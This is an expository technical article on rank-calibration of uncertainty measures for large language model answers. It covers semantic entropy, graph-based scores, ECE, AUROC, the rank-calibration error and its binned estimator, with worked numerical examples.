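# Rank-calibration of uncertainty measures in large language models, and post-processing methods that achieve it

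## Uncertainty scores for language-model answers and how they are judged

An uncertainty measure for a large language model takes a question and the model's answer and returns a number, which should be higher when the answer deserves less trust. Language models hallucinate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones, so people who deploy them can use this number to withhold doubtful answers or send them to a human for checking. Rank-calibration is a minimal standard for any such measure, requiring that answers with higher uncertainty be worse on average. This section describes the scores and the problems with older ways of judging them, which show why even a minimal standard is useful.

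A confidence measure is an uncertainty measure with the direction reversed and values between 0 and 1. Some papers draw a further distinction. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses "uncertainty" for a property of the question alone and "confidence" for a property of one particular answer, while *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as mostly interchangeable. It is simpler to use the terms only to indicate direction and range, and to state separately whether each score depends on the answer.

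### Scores from the probability of the text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. It can pick the most probable token or draw one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. With random draws, the same question can produce different answers, and several uncertainty measures depend on this variation.

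Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $y_\ell$ for its $\ell$-th token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus its logarithm:

$$U_{\text{NLL}}(x,y) = -\ln P(y\mid x) = -\sum_{\ell}\ln P(y_\ell\mid x,\,y_{<\ell}).$$

It measures how improbable this exact wording was. It depends on the answer, starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

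Each further token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers look uncertain merely because they are long. An answer of twenty tokens with probability 0.9 each has an NLL of 2.11, while an answer of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has an NLL of 1.39. The longer answer therefore scores as more uncertain, although each of its tokens is more probable. The length-normalised NLL divides by the number of tokens, which gives 0.11 and 0.69 and reverses the order. Its exponential is perplexity, which starts at 1 instead of 0. Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on the task. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing by length assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which may well be false for trivia questions, where the reference answer is a word or two. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues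 (2024) normalise anyway in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that the practice has little theoretical justification.

### Scores from repeated sampling

Both forms of NLL are about wording, and wording can vary while the meaning stays put. Kuhn and colleagues give a small example. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The ordinary entropy of this distribution, which is the average NLL over the possible answers, is 0.94. But the first two answers say the same thing. Merge them, so that the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. That is the semantic entropy,

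$$U_{\text{SE}}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x),$$

where $c$ runs over meanings instead of strings. It measures how scattered the meanings of the model's possible answers are.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers sample a handful (Farquhar and colleagues use ten) and cluster them by meaning. A second model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, puts two answers in the same cluster if each follows from the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues checked this step against 300 hand-labelled generations and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage. Clustering can still fail. In one case from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The clustering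 step treated these as different meanings, so the entropy was high for what was arguably a single answer.

Semantic entropy depends only on the question, so a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question receive the same score. A model that repeats the same false answer every time has an entropy near zero.

Semantic entropy can in principle range from 0 to infinity, but the actual range depends heavily on the estimator. A discrete version, which replaces the probability of a meaning with its share of the samples, cannot exceed $\ln M$ for $M$ samples, or 2.30 for ten. Kuhn and colleagues' estimator averages the negative logs of raw probabilities and has no such limit. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced rank-calibration, reports values above 100.

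The affinity-graph measures of Lin and colleagues use only the sampled text, so they work with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, still counts them among the state-of-the-art methods.

The recipe starts from $m$ sampled answers. For each pair one computes a similarity $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, usually with the same kind of entailment model, and treats the answers as points in a network whose links have these weights. The degree of an answer is its total similarity to all the samples, itself included: $d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}$. With $W$ for the matrix of similarities and $D$ for the diagonal matrix of degrees, the graph Laplacian is $L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$. Two of the measures are

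$$U_{\text{EigV}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k),\qquad U_{\text{Deg}}(x)=1-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i .$$

The eigenvalue measure is a soft count of distinct meanings, and the degree measure is the average dissimilarity between samples. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the question asks which city had Zeus as its patron god, and the samples are "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 1, so $U_{\text{EigV}}=2$, which is the number of meanings. The degrees are 2, 2 and 1, so $U_{\text{Deg}}=1-5/9\approx 0.44$. Graded similarities make the count fractional. The formula keeps the eigenvalue measure between 1 (all samples agree) and $m$ (no two have anything in common), although Huang and colleagues list its range as 0 upwards.

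Eccentricity, the third measure, takes the eigenvectors of $L$ that belong to its $k$ smallest eigenvalues and uses them as coordinates for the answers. If $v_j$ is the position of answer $j$ and $\bar v$ the centre of all the positions, then

$$U_{\text{Ecc}}(x)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert v_j-\bar v\rVert^2},$$

which is how far the answers spread around their centre. Huang and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, though with unit-length eigenvectors this formula allows values up to $\sqrt{k}$.

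All three depend only on the question, but degree and eccentricity also have versions that score single answers. The degree version is $d_j/m$, which gives "Olympia" 2/3 and "Corinth" 1/3. Lin and colleagues found that the single-answer versions generally predicted the quality of individual answers better.

### Scores from asking the model

One can also ask the model whether an answer is correct. To compute P(True), one samples several answers, lists them in a new prompt along with the answer being tested, and asks whether that answer is (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "a". Farquhar and colleagues include up to 20 worked examples with known verdicts in the prompt, which helps. Verbalized confidence is a cruder method, in which Huang and colleagues give the model a question and an answer and ask for its confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100. Both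 methods measure confidence in a particular answer. Both scores lie between 0 and 1 once the percentage is divided by 100, and subtracting either from 1 gives an uncertainty measure.

A confidence score can look like a probability without matching the chance that the answer is correct. Shorinwa and colleagues show a model generating the wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, followed by a statement that it was "100% confident" in the answer.

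| Measure | What the number reflects | Range | Depends on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | improbability of the wording | 0 to ∞ | yes |
| Length-normalised NLL | the same, per token | 0 to ∞ | yes |
| Semantic entropy | scatter of meanings | 0 to ∞; at most $\ln M$ if discrete | no |
| Eigenvalue | soft count of meanings | 1 to $m$ | no |
| Degree | average dissimilarity | 0 to 1 | no |
| Eccentricity | spread around the centre | 0 to $\sqrt{k}$ | no |
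| P(True) | probability of the verdict "true" | 0 to 1 (confidence) | yes |
| Verbalized confidence | percentage the model states | 0 to 1 (confidence) | yes |

### Grading the answers

Testing whether these uncertainty scores are informative requires grading each answer with a correctness score. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so "It's Paris" scores 0 when the reference is "Paris". This is too harsh for free text, so most work uses a less strict measure.

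Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Huang and colleagues define the score as the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference. METEOR also compares words, but accounts for fluency and word order. Word overlap can be a poor guide to truth. For example, if the reference is "He was born in York", the answer "He was not born in York" contains all of its words in the right order and gets a perfect Rouge-L score under this definition. Embedding similarity turns both texts into vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Huang and colleagues use vectors of 768 numbers.

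The remaining option is to have another model grade the answers. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each answer from 0 to 1 against the reference, and a human check found its judgements about 95% accurate. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a yes or no on sentence-length answers, because overlap scores that penalise extra words are unsuitable for comparing a full sentence with a two-word reference.

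Most of these grades are continuous, the exceptions being exact match and the yes-or-no judge, but the usual statistics for judging uncertainty require every answer to be either right or wrong. Evaluators therefore pick a cut-off $\tau$ and count an answer as right if its grade is at least $\tau$. For example, Lin and colleagues use a question about why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, with the reference answer "close quarters and poor hygiene". An answer of "poor hygiene" matches two of the five reference words and has a Rouge-L of 0.4. It counts as right with a cut-off of 0.3, which Kuhn and colleagues use for Rouge-L, but wrong with a cut-off of 0.5. Huang and colleagues see no principled way to choose the cut-off, and the choice can change which uncertainty measure appears best.

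### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

Suppose the grades are now 1 or 0. A confidence measure $C$ is calibrated if, among answers with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are right:

$$P(\text{right}\mid C=c)=c .$$

If confidence scores are well calibrated, 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 should be right. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, a systematic review with question-answering experiments, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) found that recent models were overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others.

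Ten invented answers are enough to show how one measures the departure. Five have confidence 0.9, and three of those are right. The other five have confidence 0.4, and two of those are right. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the fraction right on the vertical, so that calibrated scores fall on the diagonal. Here the point (0.4, 0.4) is on it and the point (0.9, 0.6) hangs below it, which is what overconfidence looks like. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal,

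$$\text{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,P(\text{right}\mid C)-C\,\bigr| ,$$

and for the ten answers it is half of 0.3 plus half of 0, or 0.15.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how a score orders the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. (Kuhn and colleagues print this definition with the direction reversed, evidently by mistake.) A score that separates right from wrong answers perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and a useless score has 0.5. The ten answers contain five right and five wrong, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in nine pairs, the two tie in twelve, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in four, so AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.6. Relabeling the confidence of 0.9 as 0.6 reduces ECE to zero but leaves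 AUROC unchanged, because the order is the same. On real data, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy.

ECE makes no sense for a score that runs from 0 to infinity, because it takes the difference between the score and the fraction of right answers, which cannot exceed 1. If a group of answers has an NLL of 3, the gap is at least 2 however many of them are right. An answer that the model was certain to produce has an NLL of 0, so if such answers are always right, the gap is 1, the largest possible for a real probability.

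There are many ways to convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, and they give different errors. Suppose half of the answers with an NLL of 3 are right. The conversion $e^{-U}$ gives them a confidence of 0.05, which differs from their accuracy by 0.45, while $1/(1+U)$ gives 0.25, which differs by 0.25. Both conversions rank the answers in the same order, so the difference in ECE comes entirely from the conversion. Although $e^{-U}$ is a real probability, that doesn't make it a better choice, because it is the probability of a string of words rather than of their meaning. In the example above, the model gave the string "Paris" a probability of only 0.5 but gave its meaning 0.9.

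Recalibration uses graded answers to fit a conversion from raw uncertainty scores to probabilities, but ECE then evaluates the fitted score instead of the original. AUROC works with scores in any range, but it requires a cut-off between right and wrong answers, and there is no clear way to choose one. A simpler test is whether higher raw scores correspond to worse answers, which requires neither probabilities nor right-or-wrong labels.

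## What rank-calibration requires and how it relates to ordinary calibration

Huang and colleagues turn this test into a definition by looking at the average grade at each value of the score. Write $A$ for an answer's correctness score and $U$ for its uncertainty. The correctness curve is

$$\text{reg}(u)=\mathbb{E}[A\mid U=u],$$

the average correctness score of answers whose uncertainty equals $u$ ("reg" stands for regression function). The average covers questions drawn from a dataset and answers drawn from the model. The curve therefore belongs to a combination of measure, model, dataset and grading method, and a measure that does well on trivia questions may do badly elsewhere.

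Ideally the curve falls as uncertainty rises. An uncertainty measure is rank-calibrated if, for every value $u$ that it can take,

$$P(U\le u)=P\bigl(\text{reg}(U)\ge \text{reg}(u)\bigr).$$

The left side is the share of answers with uncertainty no higher than $u$. The right side is the share with expected correctness no lower than $\text{reg}(u)$. An answer's expected correctness is the height of the curve at its uncertainty, whatever grade the answer received. For example, if an answer is among the 10% with the lowest uncertainty, it must also be in the top 10% for expected correctness.

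Both sides are shares of answers, so replacing $U$ with $e^U$, or with any other strictly increasing function of $U$, changes neither. The condition also concerns only averages, so some answers with low uncertainty can be wrong and some with high uncertainty can be right, provided that the averages come in the right order. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the idea in the same sense, to check whether uncertainty is "consistently ordered against expected response quality".

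The equation holds exactly when the curve is strictly decreasing. If it is, an answer has uncertainty of at most $u$ exactly when its expected correctness is at least $\text{reg}(u)$, so both sides count the same answers. Conversely, suppose the equation holds, and take $u<v$ such that some answers have uncertainty above $u$ and at most $v$. Then $P(U\le v)>P(U\le u)$, so more answers have expected correctness of at least $\text{reg}(v)$ than of at least $\text{reg}(u)$, which is possible only if $\text{reg}(v)<\text{reg}(u)$.

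The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average gap between the two sides:

$$\text{RCE}=\mathbb{E}_U\Bigl|\,P_{U'}\bigl(\text{reg}(U')\ge\text{reg}(U)\bigr)-P_{U'}(U'\le U)\Bigr| .$$

Here $U$ and $U'$ are the uncertainties of two answers drawn independently at random. The inner probabilities give the first answer's rank among all the others, and the outer average is over all the ranks it could have.

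### A measure with four levels

Suppose an uncertainty measure takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, each for a quarter of the answers, and the true average correctness at these levels is 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. Estimating these averages from a finite set of answers raises separate problems. Levels 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, because answers at level 3 are more correct on average than answers at level 2.

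| Level $u$ | $\text{reg}(u)$ | $P(U\le u)$ | $P(\text{reg}(U)\ge\text{reg}(u))$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At level 2, half of the answers have uncertainty of 2 or less, but three quarters of them (levels 1, 3 and 2) have expected correctness of 0.5 or more. The measure ranks these answers too favourably. At level 3 it ranks them too harshly, by the same amount. Each level holds a quarter of the answers, so

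$$\text{RCE}=\tfrac14(0+0.25+0.25+0)=0.125 .$$

In other words, an answer's percentile in uncertainty is on average 12.5 points away from its percentile in expected correctness. The calculation uses only the order of the four averages, so the result would be the same if the middle two were 0.59 and 0.61.

The RCE is also above zero when different uncertainty levels have the same expected correctness. Suppose the averages are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. At level 2, half of the answers have uncertainty of 2 or less, while three quarters have expected correctness of 0.6 or more, which leaves a gap of 0.25. The other three gaps are zero, so the RCE is 0.0625. Merging levels 2 and 3 removes the error, because three quarters of the answers are then at or below the merged level and three quarters have expected correctness of at least 0.6.

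Huang and colleagues informally describe the curve as "monotone decreasing", which obscures this. If the curve never rises but is flat in places, then $U\le u$ still implies $\text{reg}(U)\ge\text{reg}(u)$, but the reverse can fail, so the left side of the condition can be smaller than the right. It is debatable whether a flat stretch should count as an error, since preferring level 2 answers to level 3 answers in this example neither helps nor hurts.

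For a confidence measure $C$, the definition only needs one inequality turned round. With $\overline{\text{reg}}(c)=\mathbb{E}[A\mid C=c]$,

$$\text{RCE}=\mathbb{E}_C\Bigl|\,P_{C'}\bigl(\overline{\text{reg}}(C')\ge\overline{\text{reg}}(C)\bigr)-P_{C'}(C'\ge C)\Bigr| .$$

The formula $C=1-U/5$ turns the four levels into confidences of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The RCE is still 0.125, because the order is the same. If answers are graded right or wrong, these confidences also have an ECE. They differ from the actual correctness of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 by 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15.

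### Calibration is rank-calibration with the right labels

When answers are graded right or wrong, ordinary calibration implies rank-calibration, and a rank-calibrated measure can be calibrated by relabelling its values. Huang and colleagues state this precisely in Theorem 1. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

- If $U$ is rank-calibrated, there is exactly one strictly decreasing function $g$ for which the confidence measure $g(U)$ is calibrated.
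- If $C$ is a calibrated confidence measure, then $h(C)$ is a rank-calibrated uncertainty measure for every strictly decreasing function $h$.

To prove the existence of $g$, take the correctness curve itself. Because grades are 0 or 1, the average grade at $u$ is the probability of a right answer at $u$, so $\text{reg}(u)$ lies between 0 and 1. Rank-calibration makes the curve strictly decreasing. Different uncertainty values then have different heights, so knowing $\text{reg}(U)$ is as good as knowing $U$, and

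$$P\bigl(A=1\mid \text{reg}(U)\bigr)=P(A=1\mid U)=\text{reg}(U).$$

This is the definition of calibration for the score $\text{reg}(U)$.

No other choice works. If $g$ is strictly decreasing, knowing $g(U)$ is also as good as knowing $U$, so $P(A=1\mid g(U))=\text{reg}(U)$. If $g(U)$ is calibrated, the same probability equals $g(U)$. Hence $g$ and the correctness curve agree at every value that $U$ takes. (Elsewhere one can draw $g$ as one likes.)

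In the other direction, start with a calibrated $C$ and set $U=h(C)$. A strictly decreasing $h$ never sends two confidences to the same number, so $\mathbb{E}[A\mid U]=\mathbb{E}[A\mid C]=C$. For any confidence $c$ and the corresponding uncertainty $u=h(c)$,

$$U\le u\iff C\ge c\iff \text{reg}(U)\ge \text{reg}(u).$$

The outer two statements describe the same event, so they have the same probability, which is the condition for rank-calibration.

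Suppose the averages of the four-level measure were 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which decrease as uncertainty rises. The measure would be rank-calibrated, and the only calibrated rescaling would be $g(u)=1.1-0.2u$, which maps the four levels to these averages. Applying $h(c)=-\ln c$ to the calibrated confidences gives uncertainties of 0.11, 0.36, 0.69 and 1.20, which are again rank-calibrated. With the original averages of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, no strictly decreasing rescaling is calibrated, because a calibrated rescaling must map each level to its average, and the average rises between levels 2 and 3.

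A rank-calibrated confidence measure can still be badly calibrated. A model might give the correctly ordered levels confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. The RCE is 0, but the confidences differ from actual correctness by 0.09, 0.28, 0.47 and 0.66, so the ECE is 0.375. The theorem guarantees that some rescaling would remove this error, but finding it requires knowing the correctness curve, and therefore graded answers.

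### Grades between right and wrong

The proof needs right-or-wrong grades at only one point, where it reads the average grade as a probability. Without that reading, everything else stands, with calibration in a more general sense. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, define a prediction $f(X)$ of a real-valued outcome $Y$ as expectation-calibrated if

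$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]=f(X).$$

They trace the definition to Tarpey and Flury, who introduced it in 1996 as "self-consistency". For language models, $Y$ is the grade of the answer and $f(X)$ is the rescaled score. If $U$ is rank-calibrated with respect to Rouge-L, then $\text{reg}(U)$ is the only strictly decreasing rescaling of $U$ that correctly predicts the average Rouge-L. It has the same range as the grade, so it need not stay between 0 and 1 if the grade can be negative, as cosine similarity can.

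When correctness is measured by a continuous score such as Rouge-L, the expected score can't be read as the share of answers that are right. An expected Rouge-L of 0.6 could mean that every answer scores 0.6, or that 60% match the reference completely and the rest share no words with it. Someone deciding whether to show an answer to a user may care a great deal about the difference.

A measure that is rank-calibrated for a continuous grade may not remain so when the scale of the grades changes. Suppose every answer at the lower of two uncertainty levels has a grade of 0.4. At the higher level, 30% of answers have a grade of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.3. The measure is rank-calibrated because the average grade falls as uncertainty rises. If an answer instead counts as right when its grade is at least 0.5, no answer is right at the lower level and 30% are right at the higher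 one, so the order reverses. Squaring the grades also reverses it, because the averages become 0.16 and 0.30.

RCE therefore removes the arbitrary cut-off, as Huang and colleagues intended, but the result still depends on how the grading method spaces its grades. This matters when one evaluation uses both binary and continuous grades. For example, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* applies a cut-off to a continuous grade, F1@32, to compute AUROC, but keeps the continuous version for rank-calibration. A measure could do well on one statistic and badly on the other only because of the grading.

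### RCE and ECE away from zero

A confidence measure with an ECE of 0 also has an RCE of 0 (Theorem 1). The two errors have no other general connection. When answers are graded right or wrong, for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in $(0, 1/2]$, some confidence measure has an RCE of $\alpha$ and an ECE of $\beta$ (Proposition 1 of Huang and colleagues).

The construction uses measures whose confidence is unrelated to correctness, so the same fraction $1/2+\beta$ of answers is correct at every confidence level. The confidence levels lie symmetrically around 1/2, so they average 1/2, and none is above $1/2+\beta$. The ECE is therefore the fraction of correct answers minus the average confidence, which is $\beta$.

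The RCE depends on how the answers are spread over the levels. On a flat curve every answer has the same expected correctness, so $P(\overline{\text{reg}}(C')\ge\overline{\text{reg}}(C))=1$, and the gap at $C$ is $1-P(C'\ge C)=P(C'<C)$. Averaged over $C$, this is the chance that the second of two randomly drawn answers has strictly lower confidence than the first. By symmetry that is half the chance that their confidences differ. With shares $p_1,\dots,p_K$ of answers at the $K$ levels,

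$$\text{RCE}=\frac{1-\sum_k p_k^2}{2}.$$

For $K$ equally common levels this is $(1-1/K)/2$, or 0.25 for two levels and 0.375 for four. To reach the values in between, Huang and colleagues give $K-1$ of the levels an equal share $p$ of the answers, place them in pairs around 1/2, and put the remaining answers at exactly 1/2. They then choose $p$ so that the sum of the squared shares equals $1-2\alpha$, which is possible when $K$ is at least $1/(1-2\alpha)$. An RCE of exactly 1/2 requires a continuous score, so there they spread confidence evenly between $1/2-\beta$ and $1/2+\beta$.

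In the simplest case, half of the answers have confidence 0.4, the other half have confidence 0.6, and 60% of the answers in each half are correct. The ECE is 0.1 and the RCE is 0.25. If all the answers were correct, the ECE would rise to 0.5 and the RCE would stay at 0.25.

The two errors can also disagree for measures that carry some information, unlike those in this construction, which are all useless for telling good answers from bad ones. The confidences of 0.99 to 0.96 above had an RCE of 0 and an ECE of 0.375. The opposite pattern occurs when four equally common confidences are 0.9, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.3, and the corresponding fractions of right answers are 0.9, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.3. The ECE is only 0.01 because the confidences are almost exact, but the RCE is 0.125 because the middle two levels are in the wrong order.

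The proposition also implies that the RCE can jump when the ECE barely changes. The RCE must be 0 when the ECE is 0, but it can be 1/2 when the ECE is only 0.001. This happens, for example, when confidence is spread evenly between 0.499 and 0.501 and 50.1% of answers are right at every confidence level. Such small differences in confidence wouldn't change anyone's decision, but they still rank the answers, in an order unrelated to accuracy.

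### Useless, inverted and constant scores

The same flat-curve calculation applies to a continuous uncertainty score that is unrelated to correctness. An answer at uncertainty percentile $p$ has a gap of $1-p$, which averages 1/2 over all percentiles. If the score is instead fully inverted, so that expected correctness rises strictly with uncertainty, the fraction of answers with expected correctness at least as high is $1-p$. The gap is then $|1-2p|$, which also averages 1/2.

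An RCE of 1/2 therefore doesn't show whether a score is useless or inverted. The difference matters because negating an inverted score makes it rank-calibrated, while no change to a useless score's values will make it informative.

The RCE can exceed 1/2 when a curve combines ties with reversals, as the last row below shows with four equally common levels.

| Average correctness at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Gaps | RCE |
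|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5625 |

A constant score is as uninformative as a random one, but its RCE is 0. Every answer has the same uncertainty and the same expected correctness, so both probabilities in the definition equal 1. Ordinary calibration has the same problem. If 60% of a model's answers are right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 produces an ECE of 0. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel similarly observe that, for real-valued outcomes, a calibrated prediction that uses none of the available information equals the overall mean. A low RCE is therefore useful only if expected correctness also varies across the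 values of the score.

The difference between 0 and 1/2 is due entirely to ties. Adding a little random noise to a constant score raises its RCE from 0 to 1/2 without changing how informative it is about the answers. RCE therefore favours measures with few distinct values. For instance, discrete semantic entropy depends only on cluster sizes, and ten samples can be split into clusters by size in only 42 ways, so it can take at most 42 values. A useless measure with so few values would have a lower RCE than a useless continuous one.

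### Other uses of "rank" and "RCE"

Several quantities with similar names measure something else. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose a statistic called rankECE, which estimates ordinary calibration error. They sort $n$ predictions by confidence, subtract the confidence $Z_i$ from the outcome $Y_i$ (1 or 0), multiply each difference by that of the next prediction in the list, and add up:

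$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_i-Z_i)(Y_{i+1}-Z_{i+1}).$$

Neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same confidence, so their outcomes behave like two independent draws at that confidence. The average product is then close to the squared gap between confidence and actual correctness. Sorting only serves to find neighbours without choosing bins, and the size of the confidence still matters. For example, confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 have an RCE of 0, but the squared calibration error that rankECE approximates is about 0.19.

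Rank correlation is closer to rank-calibration, but it compares scores with the grades of individual answers instead of with average grades. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) develops a rank correlation coefficient that equals AUROC when answers are graded only as right or wrong. For a confidence measure, the coefficient reaches its maximum of 1 only if the grade is a non-decreasing function of the score. With right-or-wrong grades, this means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Rank-calibration permits many exceptions to this. The coefficient also stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the grades, whereas RCE can change, as it did when the grades were squared.

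Huang and colleagues distinguish their use of "rank" from that of Penha and Hauff (2021), who used it for comparing the relevance of candidate responses when sorting predictions into bins for ECE. The abbreviation RCE is also ambiguous. In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024), a paper about regression, RCE is the relative difference between the root of the mean predicted variance and the root of the mean squared error, and involves no ranking.

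## Estimating the rank-calibration error from data

The RCE depends on the correctness curve, which has to be estimated. With a continuous score such as NLL, almost every answer has its own uncertainty value, and a single grade is a poor estimate of the average grade at that value. Huang and colleagues therefore group answers with similar uncertainty and treat each group as one level. They call the resulting estimate the empirical RCE.

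### The estimator step by step

Start with $n$ graded answers, where answer $i$ has uncertainty $u_i$ and correctness score $a_i$.

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and cut the list into $B$ bins of equal size. Huang and colleagues use 20 bins, so the 11,322 questions of TriviaQA give about 566 answers per bin.
2. In each bin $b$, average the uncertainties to get $\text{uct}_b$ and the correctness scores to get $\text{crc}_b$.
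3. For each bin, find the share of the other $B-1$ bins whose average uncertainty is no higher, and the share whose average correctness is no lower.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two shares and average it over all answers.

With equal bins, the formula is

$$\widehat{\text{RCE}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\frac{\#\{b'\ne b:\text{crc}_{b'}\ge\text{crc}_b\}}{B-1}-\frac{\#\{b'\ne b:\text{uct}_{b'}\le\text{uct}_b\}}{B-1}\right| .$$

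Bins with equal numbers of samples suit the rank-calibration error because it is built on percentiles. For ECE, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that such bins give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) apply the same method with 20 bins to machine-written X-ray reports. Their formula also compares each bin with itself, which adds one to both counts and so leaves their difference unchanged.

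The four-level measure has average correctness 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 at its levels. Suppose we use one bin per level and have enough data for the bin averages to be exact.

| Bin | Average correctness | Other bins with uncertainty no higher | Other bins with correctness no lower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

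The empirical RCE is (1/3 + 1/3)/4 = 1/6, or about 0.167, while the true RCE is 0.125. They differ only because the estimate counts one misplaced bin as a third of the other bins, while the definition counts it as a quarter of all the answers. As long as the bins have different average uncertainties, the estimate is $B/(B-1)$ times the RCE of the binned score. This factor is 4/3 for four bins and about 1.05 for 20.

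Too few bins can hide an error completely. With two bins, levels 1 and 2 merge into a bin with average correctness 0.7, and levels 3 and 4 merge into one with 0.5. These averages are in the right order, so the empirical RCE is 0. Chatterjee and Barber point out that binned ECE can also be zero for a miscalibrated model. Using more bins reveals more reversals but leaves fewer answers in each bin, so the averages become noisier.

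### Reading an indication diagram

An indication diagram plots the same comparison bin by bin. The horizontal axis is the percentile of uncertainty, and each bar's height is the percentile of the bin's average correctness. If the measure is rank-calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

For the four-level measure, the line has heights of 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%, while the bars have heights of 100%, 33%, 67% and 0%. The second bar is below the line because its answers are worse than their low uncertainty suggests. Huang and colleagues call such a measure overoptimistic at that level. The third bar is above the line, so the measure is overpessimistic there. The empirical RCE is the average distance between the bars and the line.

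The diagram can therefore locate a problem that a single number does not show. Huang and colleagues compare NLL and eccentricity for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, and find that eccentricity tends to assign high uncertainty to good answers in the upper part of its range.

However, the bars show ranks, which always spread over the whole axis. If 20 bins have distinct average correctness values between 0.59 and 0.61, the tallest bar still reaches 100% and the shortest is at 0%, while a reliability diagram would show a nearly flat row of points. Printing the bin averages next to an indication diagram lets readers tell a large reversal from a trivial one.

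### What counts as a high value

It helps to know what the estimator gives for a useless score. Suppose the score is continuous and unrelated to correctness. The bins then have different average uncertainties, but only chance determines the order of their average correctness. For any one bin, its position $i$ in the uncertainty order and its position $j$ in the correctness order are like two independent draws from $1,\dots,B$. The average distance between two such draws is $(B^2-1)/(3B)$. Dividing by $B-1$ gives

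$$\mathbb{E}\,\widehat{\text{RCE}}=\frac{B+1}{3B},$$

which is 0.35 for 20 bins.

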